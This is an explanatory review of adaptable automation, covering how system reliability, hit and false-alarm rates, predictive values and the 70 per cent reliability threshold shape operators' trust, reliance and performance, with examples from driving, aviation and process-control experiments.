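# How system reliability affects operator trust, reliance and performance under adaptable automation

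## What adaptable automation is and how it is studied

Adaptable automation is automation whose level or scope the human operator, such as a pilot, plant controller or motorist, can change during a task. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) define it by the operator's freedom to decide when, and to what extent, to delegate tasks. How well it works depends a good deal on the system's reliability, the share of cases in which it does its task correctly, because operators need some idea of that reliability before they can sensibly decide how much to delegate.

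A car trip can illustrate most of the ideas in adaptable automation. A driver leaves home steering, braking and accelerating herself. On the main road she sets cruise control, and the car holds her speed while she steers. On the motorway she adds lane keeping, then switches to hands-free driving, and before her exit she takes the wheel again. She has changed the level of automation four times, each time based on her own judgement of the road, the car and herself.

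Her job also changes on the hands-free stretch, where she exercises what engineers call supervisory control. She watches the machine for deviations and takes over when necessary. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* predicts the same role for controllers in highly automated towers and centres. Lee and Seppelt argue in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that monitoring a task is qualitatively different from performing it. When a driver steers manually, she sees and feels the effect of each wheel movement, and this guides her next one. With lane-keeping automation, she may still see the road but no longer feel those forces through the steering wheel.

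### Stages and levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. When a lorry ahead slows down, for example, radar measures the gap and software works out that it is closing. The driver or the car then decides to brake instead of changing lanes, and one of them applies the brakes. A collision warning covers the first two stages and leaves the rest to the driver, while hands-free driving covers all four.

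A level of automation describes how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine does and how much authority it has. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* summarises the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale as running from fully manual control at level 1 to fully automated control at level 10. Other researchers have their own scales. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) took one of their experimental conditions from the fifth level of a taxonomy by Endsley and Kaber. At that level, the computer lists options, the human picks one or thinks of another, and the computer carries out the choice.

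A single number for the level of automation leaves out much about how a human and a machine share work. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, distinguish who performs a function, who is responsible for the outcome, and who may change how the function is performed. In hands-free driving, the car steers, but the driver may still be responsible for a crash. Problems arise when the party responsible for a result lacks the authority to secure it. Miller, in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, treats a level as a label for a range of fairly similar relationships between human and machine. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, redefine it as a pattern of roles and authorizations attached to particular tasks. Two experiments that both report an "intermediate" level may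 therefore have tested quite different arrangements, so readers need to check what the machine did and what it needed permission for.

### Who changes the level

With fixed automation, designers divide the work between human and machine in advance, and the division does not change. With adaptive automation, the system changes its own level or scope during the work, whereas with adaptable automation, the operator makes those changes.

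An adaptive system needs a trigger to change its level of automation. Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction*, reviewed 14 empirical papers and list four triggers: a critical event, a fall in performance, a system malfunction, and a deviation in the operator's psychophysiological measures, such as heart or brain activity. The time or the vehicle's location can also be a trigger. According to the driving paper *Adaptive automation*, a car's software could take on more of the work when it detected that the driver was overloaded, and could drop to a lower level of automation, or return control altogether, to regain an inattentive driver's attention.

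Some designs resist the sorting. One is the system that proposes an action and waits for consent. In the condition that Le Blanc and colleagues took from Endsley and Kaber, an alert appears when a process begins to leave its permitted range. It shows a remedy, an estimated time to the event, and two buttons, "confirm" and "disregard". The operator decides a great deal here, but the arrangement in which the machine proposes, the human approves and the machine executes never changes. That makes it fixed automation under what Feigh and colleagues call management by permission. (The operators could also ignore every alert and work by hand, so the real division of labour varied even though the nominal level did not.)

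The answer is different if the proposal is to change the level of automation itself. A driver who accepts a dashboard offer to turn on lane keeping has changed the level, so the system is adaptable with a prompt. If lane keeping would instead start five seconds after the message unless she objected, the system would make the change and she could only veto it. Engineers call this management by exception, and a level change made this way is adaptive.

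With some lane-keeping systems, the driver switches the system on, but it switches itself off when the road markings fade. Such a system is adaptable when it engages and adaptive when it disengages, so it seems more useful to classify each change of level than to label the whole product. The distinction matters in practice. Feigh and colleagues observe that researchers have focused more on what engages automation than on what disengages it, although unanticipated autopilot disengagements have caused aviation accidents.

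### Why give the operator the choice

Adaptive automation was the first answer to the limits of fixed designs. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, describes the problem it left open, which is when to give and withdraw help so that the operator stays fit to supervise the machine and take back control. Sensors can detect that a pilot's heart rate has risen, but they cannot establish that the pilot would be better off with more automation. In adaptable systems, the operator makes that judgement.

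Miller and Parasuraman expected this to improve situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next), balance workload better and improve overall performance. Part of the reasoning is that operators who keep deciding what to automate stay involved in the task and get chances to do it by hand. Operators also differ in skill and in how much control they like to keep, so a single level of automation fixed by the designer may not suit them all. In addition, an operator who changes the mode knows that it has changed, whereas a change initiated by the machine may catch the operator unprepared. Melman, Weijerman and colleagues (2022), in *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle*, cite earlier work according to which operators feel more in control and face less unpredictability when they initiate changes themselves.

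The first objection to adaptable automation is that choosing when to use it adds to the operator's work. Feigh and colleagues note that operator-initiated automation requires input, time and attention, any of which the operator may lack. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) make the same point about overtaxed pilots in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army. The problem is partly timing, because operators have the least attention to spare for arranging help when they need it most. Saghafian and colleagues add that an operator may not see the need for help until it is too late.

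Miller and Parasuraman propose delegation, which can partly reduce the effort of choosing settings. They model the interface on how a supervisor assigns work to a human subordinate, choosing which tasks to pass on, how they should be done, and how closely to check them. A single high-level instruction can then replace many separate settings. The operator still needs a moment to give the instruction and may give a bad one, so only experiments can show whether the benefits outweigh the effort of choosing.

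### The laboratory tasks

Most of these experiments use simulations, which let the experimenter schedule faults. The simulations are simple enough for people without professional training, because trained operators are scarce. Three kinds of task are common.

In simulated process control, participants run a small imaginary plant. Le Blanc and colleagues used a chemical plant with seven processes that participants had to keep within limits. Participants heated water to between 110 and 130 degrees Fahrenheit, passed it through a storage tank, and blended it with a chemical in two mixing tanks, each supplying a customer who required a certain concentration and flow. There were four conditions. In the manual condition, participants set every valve and pump. In the automatic condition, the machine did this unless the participant intervened. The third condition used the propose-and-confirm arrangement.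 In the adaptable condition, the seven processes formed four groups, each with a manual button and an automatic button. Participants could not choose every combination of settings. To automate the storage tank, for example, they also had to automate the heater tank that fed it.

Each run lasted 20 minutes and contained two changes in customer demand and two faults. In some faults the automation failed and the participant had to override it. In others a pump lost flow with no explicit warning, which tested whether the participant was monitoring the system. Other process-control simulations offer more levels of automation to choose from. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) draws on five experiments with a total of 154 operators, who used a simulated work environment with up to six selectable levels.

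NASA's Multi-Attribute Task Battery, or MATB, is based on tasks from flying. The participant does four things at once: cancels lights as they come on, tunes a radio to spoken instructions, holds a drifting circle inside a square with a joystick, and keeps two fuel tanks at 2,000 units by switching pumps that sometimes fail. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with an automation switch for each task. The experimenter sets in advance how reliably the automation performs, although a percentage alone does not specify which kinds of error the operator will meet. The software can flash a light behind a switch to suggest that the participant turn it on. It can also force a handover that the participant cannot revoke until the system allows it. One program can therefore reproduce adaptable automation,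 adaptable automation with prompts, and adaptive automation. Vogl and colleagues point out that the basic version of OpenMATB, a free alternative, can automate all four tasks but does not let the experimenter set how reliable the automation is.

Melman and colleagues studied the same contrast in a driving simulator. Twenty-four people drove a 14.3-kilometre route on which they overtook traffic, followed a straight and took sharp curves. The sensitivity of the steering varied, with a ratio of either 25:1 or 12.5:1 between the movement of the steering wheel and that of the front wheels. In one condition, the car changed the ratio at preset places. In another, the driver changed it with buttons behind the wheel, and an arrow on the dashboard advised changes at those same places, which the driver could ignore. Two further conditions kept the ratio fixed. The simulated car held 100 kilometres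 per hour throughout, which makes drivers easier to compare but prevents them from slowing down for hard stretches of road, as they usually would.

### What the experimenters measure

Lee and Seppelt give the usual definition of trust as the attitude that the automation will help achieve the operator's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Because trust is an attitude, researchers mostly measure it with rating scales during or after a run. Vulnerability is the hard part to reproduce in an experiment, since a participant who lets a simulated chemical plant overheat loses very little.

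Because reliance is behaviour, the computer can log it. Melman and colleagues recorded the proportion of time that each driver spent in the more sensitive steering setting. When operators can choose among several levels of automation, experimenters record the time spent in each level and the number of switches between them. The log also needs to distinguish delegation, in which the operator switches automation on unprompted, from compliance, in which the operator does so because a light flashed or an arrow appeared. If an experiment counts the two together, it cannot show whether operators used their own judgement or followed the machine's prompt.

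The standard instrument for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Melman and colleagues averaged the six ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Participants usually complete the questionnaire after a run; otherwise the experimenter has to stop the task. The army's version of the MATB instead sounds a tone at set intervals and gives the participant ten seconds to rate current workload from 1 to 10, which adds another interruption. Some experimenters also record heart and brain activity.

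Situation awareness is harder to measure. Le Blanc and colleagues froze the screen three times in each run and asked participants which processes were out of range, and whether a malfunction, a shutdown or a change in demand had occurred in the past three minutes. Experimenters can check these answers against the record, but the questions do not cover what is likely to happen next. After the run, participants also rated their own awareness using the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). The weakness of self-rating is that someone who missed a fault has no reason to report having missed it.

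Performance usually means the joint result of human and machine. In the chemical plant, it was the time any process spent out of range and the number of safety shutdowns. On the simulated road, it was how steadily the car kept its lane.

### Terms that clash

Terms vary between papers, sometimes enough to reverse the meaning of a finding. Feigh and colleagues use "adaptive automation" for nearly anything that changes during use, including displays, even when the operator starts the change. Saghafian and colleagues found that some authors equate "explicit" automation with adaptable automation, while others treat explicit control as a form of adaptive automation. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) groups adaptive and adaptable approaches under "flexible autonomy". In robotics, *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* uses "adjustable and adaptable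 autonomy" for systems whose level of autonomy can rise or fall during a task.

Other clashes in terminology are easier to miss. The army review by Vogl and colleagues classes an autopilot that the pilot switches on and off as static, because its level stays constant while it runs. If systems are classed by who changes the level, it is an adaptable system with two levels. Le Blanc and colleagues list "adaptable" as one of four levels of automation, although the term describes a way of moving between levels. One passage of their report also has "adaptable" where the definition describes adaptive automation. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), the word refers to the operator's choice of how much the system explains, not how much work it does.

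The term "reliance" causes the most confusion. Lee and Seppelt define it as the degree to which operators depend on automation to perform a function, and compliance as the degree to which automation changes their response to a situation. In research on alarms, compliance often means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. This second meaning is better called reliance on silence. A driver who has switched off lane keeping can still rely heavily on silence by trusting that the collision warning would have sounded if there were a hazard.

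## What it means to say that a system is 90 per cent reliable

A driver who brakes whenever her collision warning sounds is relying on most of its alarms being true. If she also looks away from the road while it is silent, she is assuming that it misses very few hazards. A system can give few false alarms and still miss many hazards, or the reverse. A figure such as "90 per cent reliable" combines both kinds of error, so an operator who knows only that figure cannot tell how to respond to an alarm or how far to trust its absence.

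### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, sorts each check by a warning system into one of four outcomes. If there is a hazard, the system either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If there is none, it either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection). Suppose that a collision warning sounds for 95 per cent of hazards and for 5 per cent of harmless checks, and that one check in 1,000 involves a hazard. Over 100,000 checks, the expected outcomes are:

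| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 hits | 4,995 false alarms | 5,090 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 94,905 correct rejections | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out the standard measures, all of which come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (hits + misses) ÷ all checks | 0.1% |
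| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections) | 5% |
| Positive predictive value: the share of alarms that are true | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 1.9% |
| Negative predictive value: the share of silences that are right | correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses) | 99.995% |
| Overall reliability | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all checks | 95% |

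The system is right 95 per cent of the time, yet fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are true. The cause is the low base rate. Harmless checks outnumber hazards by 999 to 1, so a 5 per cent error rate among them produces thousands of false alarms, against only 95 hits. The general relation is Bayes' theorem:

positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

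To make half the alarms true without losing any hits, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Overall reliability is a poor guide to how useful a warning is, because a warning that never sounded would be right in 99.9 per cent of these checks and still miss every real event.

The alarm is still informative, because the chance of a hazard is 1 in 1,000 before it sounds and about 1 in 54 afterwards. The driver therefore has good reason to look at the road, but hardly enough to make an emergency stop.

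Hazards are far more common in the laboratory than in practice, because experimenters need participants to meet enough of them. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students screen images of subway passengers' baggage, of which 30 per cent contained a knife, gun or other forbidden item. In every 100 images, an aid with 90 per cent reliability would be expected to flag 27 of the 30 dangerous bags and 7 of the 70 harmless ones, so 79 per cent of its alarms would be true. If only one bag in 1,000 contained a forbidden item, under 1 per cent of alarms would be true at the same hit and false-alarm rates. In a series of experiments that Schuler reviews, Manzey and colleagues varied the positive predictive value, the percentage of alarms that are true, from 10 to 90 per cent. They did this by changing only how often faults occurred, keeping the alarm's ability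 to tell faults from normal operation the same.

### Where designers set the threshold

Designers also choose a threshold, the strength of evidence at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more hazards and produces more false alarms. How well the system tells hazards from harmless events is a separate property, called sensitivity, which researchers usually measure as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

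where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the system does no better than chance. The collision warning in the example has a d′ of 3.3, and Zhou's 70, 80 and 90 per cent aids had values of 1.05, 1.68 and 2.56.

Two systems can therefore have the same overall reliability and make quite different errors. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested student pilots with an alert for aircraft on course to pass within three miles. The alert was right for 60 of every 80 aircraft in both experiments. Its 20 errors were ten misses and ten false alarms in one experiment, and four misses and sixteen false alarms in the other, where the alert had a lower threshold. Designers generally prefer low thresholds because they assume that a miss is worse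 than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems well over half of all alarms may be false.

### Which occasions count

Correct rejections are harder to count than hits, misses and false alarms because nothing happens, and the choice of which ones to include can greatly change a reliability figure. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, show this for Conflict Probe, software that warns American air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft come too close. Engineers had tested it on about 17,000 encounters. They defined an encounter as any pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, and a conflict as a separation of less than 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet.

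With the best settings, the software was right in 96 per cent of encounters. When Rein and colleagues excluded correct rejections, the best figure fell to 19 per cent. Many of the correct rejections involved aircraft so far apart that no controller would have worried about them. Widening the definition of an encounter would have raised the 96 per cent figure further without any change to the software. The positive predictive value was about 20 per cent at best, or four false alarms for every true one. Controllers could reasonably complain of too many false alerts while engineers reported reliability above 90 per cent.

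### Why false alarms and misses change behaviour differently

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separates compliance, the response to an alarm, from reliance on silence. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. If the warning often sounds when there is no ice, the pilot has reason to react more slowly to it but can still trust its silence. If it often misses ice, the pilot has reason to keep checking the instruments but should still act at once when it sounds. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance on silence, so that checking the instruments takes attention away from other work.

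Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested this prediction by tracking where pilots looked. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew a simulated drone through one practice leg and nine experimental ones. They flew to assigned targets and reported on them, searched a camera image for small camouflaged objects along the way, and watched gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no aid. The other three each had an auditory alert, which was perfect for one group, prone to false alarms for another (three false alarms and one miss) and prone to misses for the third (three misses and one false alarm). The experimenters told pilots whether the aid was perfect and, if not, which error to expect, but gave no percentages.

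Both imperfect aids were labelled 60 per cent reliable. That figure was calculated from four errors against ten failures, and it ignores the times when an aid was correctly silent. The false-alarm-prone aid still caught nine in ten failures, and about three-quarters of its alerts were true.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
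| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Looking time spent on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Looking time spent on the camera image, low workload | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |

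When workload was high because pilots were inspecting a target with the camera, those with either imperfect aid detected far fewer failures than pilots with no aid. Eye movements suggest that the reasons differed between the two aids. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, almost as long as unaided pilots took to notice a failure. They then spent about another seven seconds checking that the alert was true, which left little time because a failure lasted only 30 seconds. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked within 4 seconds, as promptly as those with the perfect aid, so their compliance was intact, but they did poorly on the failures that the aid did not report. During quieter periods they looked at the gauges more than unaided pilots did, and they found only 61 per cent of the camouflaged objects, against 89 per cent for the unaided group,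 though that difference was not statistically significant.

The percentages are based on few events, because each group had about ten pilots and only some of the ten failures occurred in busy periods. One result also fits Meyer's distinction poorly. The aid prone to false alarms missed only one failure, yet its users watched the gauges about as much as pilots with no aid.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) followed this up with aids that made many more errors. Thirty-two students kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 80 trials, half with a failure, the false-alarm-prone aid made 32 false alarms and no misses, and the miss-prone aid made 32 misses and no false alarms. Both were right in 60 per cent of trials. After a true alarm, participants with the miss-prone aid responded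 in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with a perfect aid. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds. They also tracked the target worse than unaided participants before any alarm had sounded, although their aid never missed a failure, so they had no need to watch the gauge.

False alarms thus reduced both compliance and reliance on silence, while misses reduced only reliance on silence. Dixon and colleagues suggest that a false alarm is so noticeable, and often so annoying, that people conclude the whole system is bad, whereas a miss may pass unnoticed. Alternatively, the constant alarms themselves may have disrupted the tracking task.

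The evidence does not show that designers should always prefer misses to false alarms. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of their traffic alert, pilots complied less but judged conflicts more accurately and flew better than they had with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. However, they did not compare this alert with one that mostly missed, and it sounded for 47 per cent of harmless aircraft, whereas the aid in the gauge experiment sounded in 80 per cent of harmless trials. Evidence from driving is mixed too. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an experiment on road-hazard warnings, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low, and some earlier simulator studies had found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

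The consequences of each type of error also matter. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that a false alarm may only make a train brake and run late, while a missed person on the track could die, so people might judge misses more harshly there. It also cites a fault-detection experiment in which an AI system missed a target and highlighted a sound area at the same time, and the harm was greater than the sum of the harms from each error alone. In radiology, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a study in which readers coped well with false AI flags. Cancers that the AI had not marked were the greater danger, because the lack of a mark could make readers search less thoroughly.

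### How behaviour follows the predictive values

Schuler combined 22 studies, published between 1996 and 2021, in which people used an imperfect diagnostic aid while doing another task. The analysis separates people who follow an aid without checking from people who check first. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang illustrate the difference with a smoke detector. One person leaves the building as soon as it rings (blind compliance), while another looks for smoke before deciding (verified compliance). When the detector is silent, people can likewise assume there is no fire or check for themselves.

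Blind compliance rose with the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that were true), with a slope of 0.74. When this share was 10 percentage points higher, people obeyed roughly 7 more alarms in every 100 without checking. Blind reliance on silence rose with the negative predictive value (the share of silences that were correct), with a slope of 0.89. Checking fell as the aid improved, with slopes of −0.52 for alarms and −0.90 for silences. People therefore seem to respond to how often an alarm or a silence has proved right, which is what they experience, and not just to overall reliability.

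The steeper slopes for silence are weak evidence that people react more strongly to misses. The two blind-response slopes did not differ significantly, and the figures for checking come from only three studies of alarms and two of silences. An experiment by Gérard and Manzey, cited by Schuler, provides more direct evidence. Blind compliance dropped by about 25 per cent when the positive predictive value fell from 90 to 70 per cent, while blind reliance on silence dropped by the same amount when the negative predictive value fell only from 98 to 93 per cent.

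How people respond to alarms depends heavily on whether they can check them. When Manzey and colleagues gave participants no way to verify alarms, many ignored a system whose alarms were usually false, the "cry wolf" effect. When participants could look up the true state of the plant, they ignored far fewer alarms, even when checking took more effort. But they ignored alarms again when their other task became more demanding.

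These averages also conceal large differences between people. Schuler and Yang gave 41 students an aid that was right in 80 of 100 trials, with 70 per cent of its alarms and 84 per cent of its silences correct. Average blind compliance rose from 29 per cent in the first quarter of the experiment to 54 per cent in the last, but few participants were close to that average by then. In the last quarter, 16 followed more than 90 per cent of alarms without checking, and 15 followed fewer than 10 per cent.

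### The 70 per cent threshold

If an aid makes enough errors, people do better without it. Wickens and Dixon tried to find the reliability below which this happens in a 2007 synthesis with 35 data points, each comparing performance with an imperfect diagnostic aid to performance without one. Schuler counts 20 studies as the source of these data points, and Rein and colleagues count 16. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 because the study had tested several reliability levels, and performance at one was significantly better or worse than at another that already differed from no aid. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the percentage of times the aid was right. The line crossed zero at 70 per cent, with a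 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77, and below that point an aid was more likely to harm performance than improve it.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) still gives a critical range of 70 to 75 per cent reliability. People sometimes keep using an aid that falls below this range. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a hard task can make people rely on an aid even when they could judge better alone, which Wickens and Dixon compared to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". The same paper notes that a hard task can also make people rely on the aid less, because the aid then makes more errors and people notice them.

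The threshold is less certain than its frequent citation suggests. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They scored results by effect size (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation) rather than by statistical significance, which depends heavily on the number of participants. Their line crossed zero at 65 per cent, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the published version of the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

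The individual results vary too much for one number to fit them all. An aid that was right 67 per cent of the time greatly helped people whose only task was an artificial visual search, but one that was right 80 per cent of the time did not help people operating a simulated drone. Differences in unaided skill probably explain part of this variation. Rein and colleagues reason that novices have plenty of room to improve, whereas experienced air traffic controllers already detect conflicts well, so even an aid with 80 or 90 per cent reliability might hinder them.

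Workload can move the threshold within a single experiment. In the drone study by Wickens and colleagues, both of the 60 per cent reliable aids more than halved response time without reducing detection when pilots had little else to do, but seriously harmed performance when pilots were busy. The studies behind the threshold also counted correct rejections inconsistently, so a 70 per cent aid in one study may have been much better or worse than a 70 per cent aid in another.

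Schuler found that people switched from mostly checking to mostly following an aid at a predictive value of about 70 per cent for alarms and 60 per cent for silences, and takes this as a sign that they check when it is worthwhile. This does not confirm the threshold, because predictive values are different from overall reliability, and people may change their behaviour at a different point from the one at which an aid stops helping. Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relation between positive predictive value and the benefit of an aid.

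The threshold also only compares a person using an aid with a person working without one, and the person and aid together may still do worse than the aid alone. Zhou tested this with 18 students, six at each level of reliability. With a simple "danger" or "safe" message, the sensitivity of student and aid together exceeded that of the aid alone by about 70 per cent when the aid was 70 per cent reliable, but by only 11 per cent when it was 90 per cent reliable. When the 90 per cent aid also gave intermediate messages such as "possible safe", students did worse than the aid would have done by itself. The groups were very small, and Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, which tends to make the combined results look better.

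Above all, the threshold concerns aids that diagnose a situation but leave the action to a person, and that make mistakes often. The aids in Rein and colleagues' analysis were wrong 2 to 40 per cent of the time, and participants either met errors in training or at least knew that the aid was imperfect. Automation that steers a vehicle or runs a plant may fail only once in thousands of hours. If a system fails once in 10,000 hours on average, an operator who supervises it for 1,000 hours a year will wait an average of ten years for a failure. Such a system is almost perfect by the standard of the 70 per cent threshold, but the threshold does not show how well the operator would cope with a failure.

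## Trust, and how it rises and falls with reliability

An operator may wait ten years to see a system fail, but she has to decide how much to use it long before then. Her own experience cannot settle the question, so her decision depends partly on trust. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) provides the usual definition of trust as an attitude held under uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter because a driver who knew exactly what her car would do next would not need to trust it, and a driver with nothing to lose if it left the lane would have little reason to care.

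### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and liking

Some definitions treat trust as a willingness to rely on something, and others as the state of having done so. Lee and See separate these with a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A driver may believe that her car holds its lane well on marked roads, trust it there, and intend to switch lane keeping on after the next junction. If heavy traffic then keeps her too busy to do so, she will not rely on the system even though her trust is high. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. An experimenter who infers trust from use will misjudge it in both cases.

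A machine's trustworthiness is how capable it really is of doing what the operator needs. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them.

Liking automation is also different from trusting it. A driver can enjoy hands-free driving but doubt it in fog, or hate the sound of a collision warning but believe every alarm. Researchers do not always separate the two. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, included "personal attachment", the extent to which operators like using the automation, among nine dimensions relevant to trust.

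### What trust rests on

According to Lee and See, operators base their trust on information about the automation's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. A driver might trust lane keeping because it has held the lane on this road for a month (performance), because she knows its camera follows the painted lines and can see that the paint is fresh (process), or because the manual describes it as a motorway system and she is on a motorway (purpose).

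Muir, who did much of the early work on trust in machines, expected this trust to develop in stages, as trust between people is supposed to, from predictability to dependability to faith. In Muir and Moray's experiment, faith came first because the operators had read a description of the automation before they saw it work. Lee and See conclude that trust draws on whatever information is available at the time. They also argue that trust is sturdier when it has several bases. For example, a driver who trusts her car only because it has never left its lane has no other reason to trust it once it does.

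Hoff and Bashir instead divide trust by its source. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes dispositional trust as a stable tendency to trust automation in general, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment, such as the weather, the manoeuvre and the driver's self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. According to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, it has an initial part, which people form before they use the system, and a dynamic part, which they form while using it. A system's reliability can directly affect only the dynamic part, so two people who have seen the same machine make the same errors may still trust it to different degrees.

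### What the questionnaires ask and what they miss

Many experimenters adapt a trust questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, which has 12 statements about the system. Five are negative, such as that the system is deceptive, that it behaves in an underhanded manner, or that the respondent is wary of it. Seven are positive, such as that the system is dependable, that it has integrity, or that the respondent is familiar with it. Muir and Moray's questionnaire has eight items. Experimenters who want a rating every minute or so usually use a single slider that runs from no trust to complete trust.

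Several of the 12 statements suit a colleague better than a machine. Familiarity also differs from trust, since a person can know a system well and distrust it for that reason. A total score can't show how trust differs between a system's functions. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which trust distinguishes one part or mode of a system from another. A driver who trusts her car's speed control but not its steering will have trouble answering a question about "the system". Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, observe that most researchers measure trust only once, at the end of the experiment, when two people may have the same score even though one has gained trust and the other has lost it.

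How trust is measured can also affect the findings. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 adults do a picture-recognition task with an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, then measured their trust in three ways.

| Aid's reliability | Slider after the last trial | Jian and colleagues' questionnaire | Muir and Moray's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
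| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

All three scores rose with reliability, but most of the rise came between 70 and 80 per cent reliability on the slider and between 80 and 90 per cent on both questionnaires. The same people gave all three sets of answers within minutes of each other, so the difference comes from the instruments.

A trust score does not show whether the trust is justified. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, notes that much research still measures trust as one overall self-report, although calibration is about how well a person's trust matches a system's performance.

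### Small gains and large losses

Lee and Moray ran the classic experiment on how trust changes in 1992. Participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days, and could set each of two pumps and a heater to manual or automatic control. They rated their trust after every trial. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each of two pump faults. Lee and See add that a fault had its largest effect immediately and a smaller, fading effect over the following trials, and that trust recovered gradually.

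Yang and colleagues measured how trust changed from trial to trial. Participants studied 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, chose which of two pictures they had seen before. They gave an initial answer, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust from 0 to 100.

| Own first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
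|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

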